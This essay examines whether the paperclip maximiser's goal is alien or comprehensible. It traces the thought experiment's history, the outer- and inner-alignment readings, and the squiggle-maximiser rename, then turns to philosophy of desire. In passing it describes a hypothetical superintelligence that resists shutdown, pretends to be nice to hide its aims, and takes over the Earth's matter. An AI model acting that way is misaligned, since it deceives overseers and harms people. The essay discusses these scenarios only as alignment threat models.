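# Is maximising paperclips an alien goal or a comprehensible one?

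## The paperclip maximiser and its two readings

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence whose only aim, pursued for its own sake, is to make more paperclips. It is a superintelligence, meaning that it far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the example since 2003 to argue that great intelligence does not guarantee good aims. In the usual version, the machine starts small, becomes more intelligent and richer, and eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

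Paperclips are a deliberately dull example. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site much concerned with AI risk, explains that hardly anyone would build such a machine and that paperclips carry little emotional charge. A machine whose goal was to cure cancer or win a war would bring readers' feelings about cancer and war into the argument.

### The goal, stated exactly

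A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For an office worker, paperclips are at most an instrumental goal, a way to keep pages together. It is easy to assume the same of the machine. In February 2004 Keith Henson, a contributor to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, suggested that a paperclip-making AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which hold papers together better, and finally give up on that task and make magnetic media. In a reply titled *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what any of that could matter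 to "a mind that only wants paperclips". Henson had treated paperclips as an instrumental goal, but they are the final goal of the machine in the thought experiment, so it would have no interest in a better way of holding papers together.

The exact definition needs two more terms. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher meaning more preferred. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action it expects to score highest on its utility function. The paperclip maximiser is then a maximiser whose utility function counts paperclips and nothing else. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, makes the counting precise: utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If *n* paperclips ever exist, and the first lasts *t*₁ seconds, the second *t*₂ seconds and so on, then

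*U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

One paperclip that lasts ten years scores the same as ten that last a year each. The trillionth paperclip adds as much to the score as the first if it lasts as long, so no number of paperclips is enough. The machine is also risk-neutral. It would give up a certain million paperclips for an even chance of 2.1 million or none, because the gamble averages 1.05 million. Human beings and forests have zero weight rather than negative weight, so destroying them does not in itself raise the score. The formula also assumes a test for what counts as a paperclip, which is harder to supply than it looks.

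Yudkowsky adds that the machine can be a bounded maximiser, so it need not be able to find the best possible action. It compares only the actions whose consequences it has worked out and prefers whichever it expects to lead to more paperclips.

The disaster comes from the instrumental goals. The wiki's editors imagine that a machine of roughly human ability would collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. It would also improve its own intelligence, because that would help it get more paperclips, although it places no value on intelligence itself. Making more paperclips takes more matter and energy. People are an obstacle because they might switch the machine off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) explains why even a very intelligent machine would not give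 up its goal. An agent weighs every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it has at the time. An agent that now cares only about paperclips can see that caring about something else would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom does not extend this to human beings, whose drives and ideals compete and who may have no top goal.

The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to perpendicular axes on a graph, where one can move along either axis without moving along the other. Yudkowsky defended the thesis in a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He imagined a being from another dimension offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources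 for every paperclip. People would find very effective ways of making paperclips, and they would still remember to harvest food and do research. He argued that an intelligence that pursued paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective, without any defect in its reasoning. The example makes it easy to believe that great intelligence can serve paperclip production. It gives less support to the idea that a mind could be coherent while caring about nothing else, since the bribed civilisation still has all its old final goals. Yudkowsky limited the thesis to "tractable" goals when speaking to Harris, and to "any compact goal" in a summary that Econlib printed in 2016. He also thinks that human values can change as people get smarter. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to the Econlib summary, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

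### Who thought of it

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom thought of the paperclip example first. The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He referred in passing to a hostile AI that had nothing but computational intelligence and used it to manufacture an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper more than four months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July. But people write conference papers well in advance, and he may have had the example in a draft by March. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom cites two items by Yudkowsky, though he credits nobody with the paperclips.

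When Harris asked whether the thought experiment was Bostrom's, Yudkowsky answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. He believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it; nobody seems to have claimed the money. LessWrong shares a wiki with the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on AI safety. The wiki's editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men "circa 2003", and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, according to the revision history. In the surviving documents, Yudkowsky used the example first, but each man may have thought of it separately, or one may have mentioned it to the other in an unrecorded conversation.

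### An order carried too far, or a goal that nobody gave

The dispute over credit for the paperclip maximiser matters because the two men told quite different stories, and both now go by that name.

In the popular reading, people give the AI its goal. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an article from an education body for the data industry, describes a capable AI that someone has told to maximise the number of paperclips. This is its only goal, and it pursues it through every obstacle, including attempts to shut it down. Other versions are set in a paperclip factory, where the order makes business sense. The machine does what people told it to do, but far too much of it. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal and the system adopted it faithfully.

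Yudkowsky thinks that this version is a distortion. He told Harris that the example began as an answer to a view he has some sympathy for, that people have no business constraining minds smarter than themselves because whatever those minds create will surely be worthwhile. He replied that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", and that the thing which scored highest on it might happen to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Nobody in this story wants paperclips. The builders aim at something sensible, but their methods leave the system with a different goal, which would be a failure of inner alignment. Once the system has enough power to satisfy that goal as it likes, it looks for whatever satisfies it with the fewest resources, which is why the shapes are so small. In a December 2018 post, Yudkowsky wrote of the most utility per gram, and if each shape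 counts once, a gram of matter scores more as a great many molecules than as one piece of bent wire.

He had two complaints about the factory. He said the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory that set out to build one, for the same reason that the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also said the laboratory's researchers are not foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worries that they may be technically unable to make it pursue any particular goal they choose, so that it ends up with a random one. Paperclips stand in for that random goal, which he takes to be worthless even on a very generous view of what might have value.

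It is less clear that the popular version corrupts an original. People attribute the story of the order to Bostrom, as TDWI does, but nobody orders any paperclips in his paper. He mentions them twice, first as an example of a "completely arbitrary" sole goal that a superintelligence could have, without explaining how it got that goal, and later as the possible result of a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system. In the second case, the builders meant well and wanted something else, as in Yudkowsky's story, but the fault lies in what they specified, as in the popular story. Bostrom ends that passage by warning that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it.

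The early record gives little support to Yudkowsky's account either. His March 2003 message is about paperclips and does not mention molecular shapes or how the machine got its goal. In the exchange with Henson a year later, he said that anyone who wants something besides paperclips should not build a process that optimises for them, which sounds more like advice about what to build than a warning about goals that arise by accident. His memory may still be right, but the evidence for what he first meant is mostly what he has said since 2018.

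### From paperclips to squiggles

The wiki's editors sided with Yudkowsky and renamed the Alignment Forum's "Paperclip maximizer" entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. In the entry, last revised in April 2023, the machine is now defined as maximising "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles" instead of paperclips. According to a historical note, the editors made the change because many people had taken the example to be about an AI with specific instructions to manufacture paperclips, and so had drawn a lesson about outer alignment when the intended lesson concerned inner alignment. The editors first stated this original intention as fact, then changed the note to the safer claim that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. Further down the page, the machine still fills space with paperclip factories.

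Some readers of the wiki objected that the two names stand for different ideas. They argued that a literal paperclip maximiser, as most people understand it, is not an example of a squiggle maximiser, and that the terms' common origin doesn't determine what either means now. In their view, the editors had replaced a story that was useful for explaining the subject to newcomers with a more specific theory about what a misaligned AI would end up doing. One objector added that he had never seen an argument that molecular squiggles were a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else.

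The objectors have the stronger case, whatever Yudkowsky had in mind in 2003. A paperclip maximiser has a utility function that counts paperclips. A squiggle maximiser maximises tiny molecular shapes that nobody asked for, because that goal arose inside the system while it was being made. A programmer who prevented one would not necessarily have prevented the other. A clearer instruction, or an upper limit on the number of paperclips, might save the factory owner, but neither would help builders whose machine never acquired the goal they specified.

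The choice of reading also affects whether the goal can be called alien. On the first reading, the goal is a human order carried to excess. Factory owners want paperclips made for reasons anyone can give, and the machine has kept the order but dropped the reasons and the sense of when to stop. Its goal is still about the objects people call paperclips. On the second reading, nobody gave the order, and what the machine pursues may correspond to no word in any human language. "Squiggle" is then an outsider's label. Somebody who hears that a machine maximises squiggles learns that it makes very many copies of some small thing, but not which thing or what would count as a defective one. Such a goal might well be foreign to people in both origin and content, while an order for paperclips is much harder to describe as foreign in either way.

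The wiki's editors used their strongest language, describing goals "completely alien to ours", when the entry was still about ordinary paperclips and not yet about squiggles, even though anybody can understand the goal "make more paperclips".

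## What it means to comprehend a goal

People who call the paperclip maximiser's goal incomprehensible usually know perfectly well what it is. Their trouble is that they cannot imagine why anything would care about it. "Comprehending a goal" can mean at least five things, and each has its own test:

- Stating it: can you describe the target well enough for someone else to tell success from failure?
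- Predicting conduct from it: given the agent's options, can you say which one it will take?
- Explaining it: can you say how the agent came to have this goal and not another?
- Seeing its point: can you say what an agent could find good or worthwhile in it?
- Sharing it: do you pursue the same thing for its own sake?

A person can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Keith Henson could state the machine's goal, but he wrongly predicted that it would move on from paperclips to report covers and magnetic media, because he took paperclips to be a means of holding papers together. A doctor might explain exactly how a brain injury left a patient with an urge to hoard newspapers, and still see nothing good in the hoard. Most people want to be liked long before they have any idea where the wish came from.

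### Planning for paperclips

The best argument that people could predict a paperclip maximiser was first made for another purpose. Yudkowsky's wiki article *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a fuller version of the offer he described to Sam Harris, in which an alien pays people a fortune for every paperclip. People would then have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot of them, and neither question is especially hard.

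Yudkowsky draws a weak and a strong conclusion. The weak one is that, since people could work out how to make paperclips for money, there could be an agent that makes them without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The strong one, which he also put to Harris, is that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. In particular, it need not be too dim to notice that paperclips are pointless.

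We can predict what the unpaid maximiser would do by using the argument in reverse and asking what we would do for the money. Anyone who wanted a great many paperclips would soon want steel, electricity and better machines. Yudkowsky expects the maximiser to do scientific research, and to pretend to be nice, as long as each leads to more paperclips. A competent maximiser would study electromagnetism even without curiosity, because it would notice that doing so helps it make paperclips. A critic who objects that an incurious machine would ignore the subject and fall behind more curious rivals has already noticed this benefit.

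Sometimes the machine's choice can be calculated from its utility function. Suppose the function counts paperclip-years, and the machine can make either one million paperclips that last ten years or three million that last two. The first batch is worth ten million paperclip-years and the second six million, so the machine makes the smaller batch.

The method helps predict how the maximiser would choose between two ways of making paperclips, but is less reliable about what it would sacrifice for them. People working for the alien's money would not turn their own children into paperclips at any price, but the maximiser would. A superintelligence would also think of plans that no human would. Our predictions about it would often be like those of a chess player facing a far stronger opponent, who can be confident of losing but cannot predict the next move.

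Even so, we could plan how to make more paperclips, which is not true of every goal that is easy to state. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state to be 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that scrambles any data into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows how to work backwards from a chosen number to data that would produce it. We could not plan for this goal however much aliens paid us. Nor could we arrange for the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, since that goal contradicts itself.

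One can predict the maximiser without sympathising with it. Yudkowsky explains why using the philosopher David Hume's distinction between claims about what is and claims about what ought to be. Which of two plans would lead to more paperclips is a question of fact, and so is whether a change to the machine's own code would lead to more. On Yudkowsky's account, one could build the entire maximiser out of questions like these. It never considers the value of anything, so when it takes a person apart for the atoms, it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. An observer could predict it perfectly and learn only what leads to paperclips, not whether paperclips are worth having. If that is right, it may be a mistake to ask why the machine finds paperclips valuable.

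### Gold, Bitcoin and speedruns

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues in *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal* (2023) that people already live with goals rather like maximising paperclips. She begins with Fnargl, an alien invented by the blogger Mencius Moldbug. Fnargl wants only gold. He is invulnerable, can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, and plans to rule the Earth for a thousand years and then leave with as much gold as he can carry.

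Moldbug concludes that Fnargl would do best to let an ordinary economy run and tax it in gold. Sending everybody down the mines would work less well, because miners need porridge and shovels, and they would dig much faster with mechanical diggers, which somebody has to build. Fnargl would also want fair courts and predictable tax rates, because people produce more when they can plan ahead. He would have less reason to maintain these towards the end of the thousand years.

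One can work out a lot of policy from Fnargl's one-word goal. Taylor adds that a simple goal makes an organisation more predictable, since everyone in Fnargl's government can judge every decision by the same standard. She is less convinced by Moldbug's claim that Fnargl's interests would match ours. She also notes that Fnargl would depend on human informants with good reasons to deceive him, though one could fix this problem in the story by giving him surveillance powers.

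Taylor's real examples include Bitcoin, which rewards people for solving cryptographic puzzles, and speedrunning, where players race to finish a video game. Number theorists work hard on theorems that rarely have a direct use. In her view these goals have little to do with human values, but people who pursue them build computers, practise reasoning and sometimes discover useful things such as the RSA encryption method. Companies that maximise profit are a less pure case, because the laws around them partly reflect what people value. She compares such goals to a MacGuffin, the object everyone in a film is chasing, which could be almost anything. A shared MacGuffin helps people work together and make consistent trade-offs.

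The examples show that people can organise a lot of activity around an arbitrary target, and that outsiders can follow what they are doing. They are weaker evidence that anyone has an arbitrary final goal. Most Bitcoin miners presumably want money. One commenter on Taylor's post objected that people speedrun for fun, whereas making paperclips isn't fun. Another thought that competitive paperclip-making might be fun in a controlled setting, as one amusement among many. Either way, the players would want the fun as well as the paperclips, or perhaps only the fun.

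This only slightly weakens Taylor's argument, which is about institutions and incentives more than about what each participant ultimately wants. She also limits it to processes that are not superintelligent. Bitcoin and companies still depend on people, so they have to leave people with some power and resources. A superintelligence could do without human help and would have a reason to stop humans from competing with it.

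### Working out a goal from conduct

Fnargl also shows why it is hard to infer an agent's final goal from its actions. A historian who had only the tax records and court rules would see a fairly ordinary government that sought gold. Nearly every long-term goal gives an agent reason to acquire energy, wealth and knowledge, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. As a commenter on Taylor's post remarked, this makes differences in values hard to notice until one side becomes powerful enough to do without the other.

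Observers can also see a paperclip maximiser where there isn't one. LessWrong's copy of the entry on squiggle maximisers links to an October 2014 post that describes how this might happen. Iron has about the most tightly bound nuclei of any element, so fusing lighter atoms or splitting heavier ones can release energy until only iron is left. A civilisation that spread between the stars and got its energy this way would leave a trail of iron. If it cared how the iron looked, it might spend a little extra effort bending it into attractive curves. To an onlooker, it would seem to be turning the galaxy into paperclips, even if its real aims were noble.

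In the discussion that followed, one contributor said that humans accidentally maximise carbon dioxide in the same sense. Another replied that producing something is not the same as maximising it. A real maximiser would take the most direct way to produce it, while humanity does many other things and produces rather little carbon dioxide given its effort and ingenuity. An observer who saw the whole iron-making civilisation, and not only its rubbish, might well tell the difference.

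A sharper test is whether the agent would drop its paperclips into a black hole, which would release still more energy from the iron. The post concedes that the paperclips might therefore survive only until the matter reached the nearest black hole. An agent that wanted energy would throw them in, while one that wanted paperclips would keep them unless it could make more by giving some up. Both agents might have bent iron in the same way for millions of years before facing that choice.

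If any two utility functions rank an agent's options in the same order, the agent will make the same choice with either, and an observer can tell which one it has only from a case where the rankings differ. A clever agent can also avoid such cases or choose deceptively in them, as Yudkowsky's maximiser would when it pretended to be nice. The paperclip maximiser seems so easy to understand partly because the storyteller states its goal at the start, whereas someone who met the machine would not be told.

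### The pebble sorters

The creatures in Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) care most about making correct heaps of pebbles. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or trade is to sort more pebbles. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. Great Leader Biko declared that a heap of 91 was correct too, and his followers copied it. Centuries later, educated opinion turned against 91, and the creatures scattered all those heaps, including Biko's original. Later still, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

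The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, a number greater than 1 that divides evenly only by itself and 1. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103, the factors the philosopher exhibited. The creatures cannot state this rule. They share the goal completely and can predict one another's verdicts on small heaps, but their intuition fails on large ones. They also cannot explain why they have this goal. Yudkowsky wonders whether it began with runaway sexual selection, in which a taste and the trait that satisfies it make each other more extreme over generations, or whether more powerful minds made the creatures as a work of art and abandoned them.

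A human reader is in nearly the opposite position. One reader admitted to missing the primes until someone else's comment mentioned them, but a reader who knows the rule can check heaps that would have started a war. Another reader complained that creatures with computers should have found the pattern themselves. Someone replied that if Yudkowsky had picked a harder pattern, his readers could not have noticed it.

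A mind can know which heaps the creatures in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* call correct without caring about any of them. In the comments, one person argued that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the creatures were talking about primes, and so would make the right heaps if they programmed it to make "correct" ones. Another pointed out that this person could already tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether they would now devote their life to prime-numbered piles. The creatures make the same mistake about AI when they assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see that 8 is wrong and therefore would not build heaps of 8.

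Learning where the goal came from would not help us much to understand it. If biologists proved the theory about sexual selection, we could explain why the creatures sort pebbles, but we would still not know what is good about a heap of 29. Some people's fascination with prime numbers gives them a reason to study primes, but a pile of 29 pebbles teaches a mathematician nothing about the number 29.

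### Four goals compared

The table marks four goals as an ordinary person would after hearing each one described. We have the last goal only as millions of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.

| Goal | State it? | Predict conduct? | Explain its origin? | See its point? | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Yes, apart from borderline paperclips | In outline | Depends on the version of the story | Doubtful | No known case |
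| Prime-sized heaps | Yes, with the rule | Yes, for the sorting | Only by guessing | No | No |
| Stamp collecting | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Some people do |
| A goal known only as network weights | Only as numbers | Only by running the network | In outline at best | Unknown | Unknown |

Many people who would never collect stamps can see what a collector enjoys about a rare stamp or a complete set, so seeing the point of a goal is much less demanding than sharing it. Maximising paperclips is harder to comprehend than collecting stamps mainly because its point is harder to see, since a paperclip maximiser has no interest in rarity, beauty or completing a set. People can state both goals equally easily, and they could probably predict the maximiser's behaviour better, because a collector has other goals too.

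In one sense, the network's weights specify the goal completely. If the network scores outcomes, one can feed in a description of an outcome and read off its score. But nobody can look at the weights and say what gets a high score in general. The engineers may have a record of every training step and still not know why training produced this goal.

The last two entries in that row have to be "unknown" rather than "no" because the weights might encode stamp collecting, kindness, or some molecular squiggle. If someone translated the weights into English, the goal could turn out to be entirely familiar. Our inability to read the goal in its current form is not enough to show that the goal itself is foreign to us.

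### Has anyone ever had this goal?

The entry "no known case" for paperclips is hard to check, but two people discussed it in the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), a post about what to expect from future machine-learning systems. One argued that human-level AI would take most of its long-term goals from human culture because it would learn from human data, and that truly alien values would need an alien cultural history.

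The other commenter agreed that people pursue a very wide range of goals, and mentioned a man trying to set a record for the longest bath in ice water. But they suspected that no human had ever adopted the explicit long-term goal of maximising paperclips in "our future light-cone", the region of space and time that our actions could affect. An AI could in principle have that goal.

The first commenter did not give an example of a human who maximised paperclips, but replied that building an AI that reliably pursued paperclips would be about as hard as building one with approximately the goals we want, and that most attempts would produce a machine that merely sought power. That may be true of what engineers are likely to build, but it doesn't address what people have wanted. By the end of the exchange, the second commenter had conceded that the claim that an AI's goals may be radically unlike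 human ones is less clear-cut than it sounds, but still thought an AI could pursue something that none of the 100 billion humans so far had pursued, such as the largest possible number of solar cells.

Probably no human has ever had the goal of maximising paperclips, but it is easy to find other goals that nobody has had. It's likely that no one has ever made it their life's purpose to put exactly 4,117 teapots on the Isle of Skye, yet anybody could understand the project well enough to help with it. For most of history, people had no concept of a light cone, so they could not set out to fill one with paperclips, happiness or anything else. Most of the 100 billion people who have ever lived also died before anyone had made a paperclip. The lack of a precedent is therefore weak evidence that a human could not have the goal.

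## Whether anyone could want paperclips for their own sake

Perhaps nobody has ever wanted paperclips for their own sake because nobody could. Some philosophers hold that people cannot want just anything, and that a want with no apparent point is not really a want. Applied to paperclips, the argument goes like this:

1. To want something is to see some good in it.
2. A bare paperclip, wanted for no further reason, has no good in it to see.
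3. So nobody can want paperclips as a final goal.

Philosophers call the first premise the guise of the good. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, traces it to Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant. "Good" here includes pleasure, comfort and revenge, and the thing wanted need not be good overall, so a smoker who wishes he could stop may still see something good in a cigarette.

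If the argument is sound, an agent cannot have a final goal in which there is no point to see, whatever the agent says or does. Seeing the point of a goal is therefore more than just one of several ways to comprehend it.

### Mud, pins, radios and grass

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, recommends an experiment to anyone who thinks people can want anything. You tell somebody that you want a saucer of mud. They will probably ask what for, and you reply that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. Unless they take you for a fool or realise you are doing philosophy, they will try to find out what attracts you about the mud. It might be a symbol of something, or you might like to have something of your own. In Anscombe's view, a man who rejected all such suggestions and insisted that he merely happened to want mud would be talking nonsense.

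He has not supplied a "desirability characterisation", Anscombe's term for a description that shows what is good about the thing and so ends the question "What's the good of it?" Bond (1981) points out in *On Desiring the Desirable* that she makes two demands here. The person must see the thing as good in some way, and that way must really be "one of the many forms of good". Someone who wants a horseshoe for luck may be wrong to think that horseshoes bring luck, but luck would be worth having if they did. Without the second demand, a paperclip lover could satisfy Anscombe by saying that paperclips are good because they are paperclips.

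Anscombe also has a case very close to paperclips. A man suddenly announces that he wants a pin, and denies wanting it for anything. When we give him one, he smiles, says his want is gratified, puts the pin down and forgets about it. Anscombe asks why we should think he wanted a pin, and not just to see whether we would take the trouble to give him one. It would be different if he went after pins, kept them near him and fought off anyone who tried to remove them. He might be an idiot, but we could recognise that he wanted to own them.

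A paperclip maximiser would go after paperclips and fight off anyone who tried to remove them. Anscombe accepts such behaviour as a sign of wanting because it looks like an interest in possessions, but the machine has no such interest, since a paperclip in someone else's desk adds as much to its score as one in its own warehouse.

In *Moral Beliefs* (1958), Philippa Foot rejects the view, held by some of her contemporaries, that a person could regard any action as good without any mistake of fact or logic. Her example is someone who says that clasping one's hands three times in an hour is a good action. She thinks nobody could understand this as a moral judgement without some special background that connected the clasping with human good or harm. She compares this to pride, which people can feel only about something they see as in some way their own, and as an achievement or an advantage.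 Later she says that the question "Why do you want that?" makes sense for some wants but not for others, such as wanting pleasure.

In *Rationality of Value Judgments* (1964), Isaiah Berlin imagines a man who pushes pins into people because he likes the feeling of a pin going into something springy. He is not cruel, and a tennis ball would do just as well. He agrees that people feel pain when he does it, and he would not like it done to him, but he cannot see why their pain should make any difference. Berlin does not doubt that the man wants to push pins into things, but concludes that he is mad, because we would not call anybody rational who was completely unable to see why pain matters, however efficiently he pursued what he wanted.

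In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines that whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, though he has no wish to hear music, news or anything else. He cannot see how this disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, and he rejects other philosophers' view that a person's reasons come from such dispositions. He argues that a desire gives someone a reason only if it involves seeing something good in what they desire.

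John Rawls is the most generous of the five. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-kept lawns. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid company. But if the man can enjoy nothing else, and nobody can change this, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him and that his life should centre on it.

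Only Anscombe concludes that the person has no such want. Foot denies that he is making a moral judgement, Berlin denies that he is sane, and Quinn denies that he has a reason for what he does. Rawls denies none of these things. The men in Berlin's and Rawls's examples also enjoy themselves. Either could tell Anscombe that he finds his hobby pleasant, and she would not ask further what is good about it.

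Quinn deliberately left pleasure out of his example, which makes it the closest of the five to a paperclip maximiser. Both involve a disposition to bring about a certain state of affairs for no further purpose. Quinn never says such a disposition is impossible. A machine could turn the Earth into paperclips even if it had no reason, in his sense, to make them.

### Wanting without seeing any good

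David Hume would have rejected the first premise. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he describes a passion as "an original existence" that does not represent anything. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but thirst does not represent the world, so it cannot be false. Hume infers that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. By this standard, a desire for paperclips could be as basic as thirst.

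When Hume describes what people actually want, he finds nothing as strange as a desire for paperclips. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because illness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't tell us. Hume and Anscombe both think that such questions come to an end. Anscombe thinks they can only end with something good, while Hume's theory of the passions allows them to end with paperclips.

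Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, explains why the first premise is so tempting. Suppose you look at your watch because you want to know the time. Your desire seems to cause you to look. You also seem to act for a reason, which means that something counts in favour of looking and you respond to it. Donald Davidson tried to combine the two explanations, by cause and by reason, by treating the desire as something like a judgement. In his example, a cook puts sage in a stew because he wants it to taste better. Davidson expresses the desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". If the cook also believes that sage will improve the taste, he can conclude that it is desirable to add sage.

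Velleman objects that small children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. Adults teach them the concept, and could hardly do so without disciplining wants the children already have. Davidson himself, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), mentions a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing.

A more careful defender of the guise of the good can say that wanting a thing means treating it as good, much as believing a thing means treating it as true, and that neither requires a separate judgement. Velleman replies that belief involves more than treating something as true, since people also do that when they daydream or assume something for the sake of argument. Belief is different because it aims to get the truth right. This is why nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than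 I really am", although anyone can assume it.

If desire aimed to get the good right in the same way, nobody could desire something while thinking of it as bad. Velleman thinks people often do this when they feel silly, self-destructive or desperate. He thinks people can desire only what seems attainable, and can merely wish for what seems impossible. A desire for a trillion paperclips could meet this condition, but someone who thought an infinite number was impossible could only wish for that many.

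Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my Good", is a test case for both sides. Anscombe thinks it makes sense because Satan could explain what is good about evil. He might despise goodness as slavish and value the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objects that this is a "rather sappy Satan" who loves liberty and glory like anybody else, whereas a properly satanic Satan would want evil while knowing that it is evil.

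Velleman's own example is a man in such despair that all constructive action seems absurd to him. He keeps the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He is not trying to feel better, since he finds that as ridiculous as any other project. He smashes the crockery because doing so seems worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed a good thing to do, even just for someone in his state.

Anscombe's defenders might answer that the smashing still has a point, because it expresses how he feels. Velleman partly agrees. He thinks despair can make it reasonable to do something bad, and that the man still cares about doing what makes sense. Alex Gregory therefore takes him to accept something like a "guise of reasons", the view that we only desire to do what we think we have reason to do.

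This limits how far the crockery example applies to paperclips. The man's mood makes his behaviour easy to understand, but a person who just wanted paperclips would have no such mood. Even so, if Velleman has described the man correctly, people can want things without seeing any good in them, and the first premise is false as it stands.

Kieran Setiya requires less than Velleman does. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues that people who act for a reason must have a view about what their reason is, but need not think it a good one. Someone bending a wire could truthfully say they were doing it so that there would be one more paperclip, even if they couldn't say why they wanted one more. By contrast, a man whom Paul Boswell calls Freudian Dave kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives, and cannot say why he is kneeling.

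Gregory points out that Setiya's claim is about intentional action, not desire. But if a person could intentionally make paperclips all day for no further reason, there seems to be little point in denying that they wanted paperclips.

Part of Anscombe's argument still holds. If a man says he wants a pin and then forgets about it, we have good reason to doubt him, whether or not wanting something requires seeing some good in it. We usually work out what people want by looking for desires that fit the rest of their lives, and David Lewis built a theory of interpretation on a similar idea. A desire for paperclips for their own sake would fit with almost nothing else about a human being, so we have reason to look for a hidden motive before accepting that someone has it, as Rawls did with the man who counts grass. This doesn't show that we will always find one.

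### How to love a paperclip

Even if wanting something requires seeing some good in it, there might be more good in a paperclip than the second premise allows. Sharon Street has defended people with very strange concerns by describing their lives in detail until the concerns begin to make sense. Her main example comes from Derek Parfit, who describes in *Interview Derek Parfit* (1995) a man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he does not care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose great agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

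Parfit used similar cases against the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. As T. R. Edward outlines the argument, a person who doesn't care about future agony still has a reason to avoid it, but the view wrongly implies that they have none. Street thinks people's reasons do depend on what they value, so she has to accept that someone with bizarre values and no confusion about facts or logic, whom she calls an "ideally coherent eccentric", can have bizarre reasons.

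Her reply to Parfit, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), begins with a case in which the man's attitude changes at midnight. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain as much as anyone would and bitterly regrets the choice he made on Monday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) compares this to a new agent taking over the man's body every Tuesday and trying to undo what the agent in control on the other days has plotted against him.

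Street also imagines a man called Indy, who remains indifferent to pain throughout Tuesday itself. Some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle in which he becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but it doesn't upset him, so scheduling an operation for that day is not so foolish.

Chappell objects that Indy does not really have the attitude Parfit described. Shut in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy might notice that his pain had stopped bothering him and work out from this that it was Tuesday. He cares about how the pain feels, and the day is only a sign of that. Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would make him feel the Tuesday suffering fully, without detachment, if necessary by making him believe that it was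 Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

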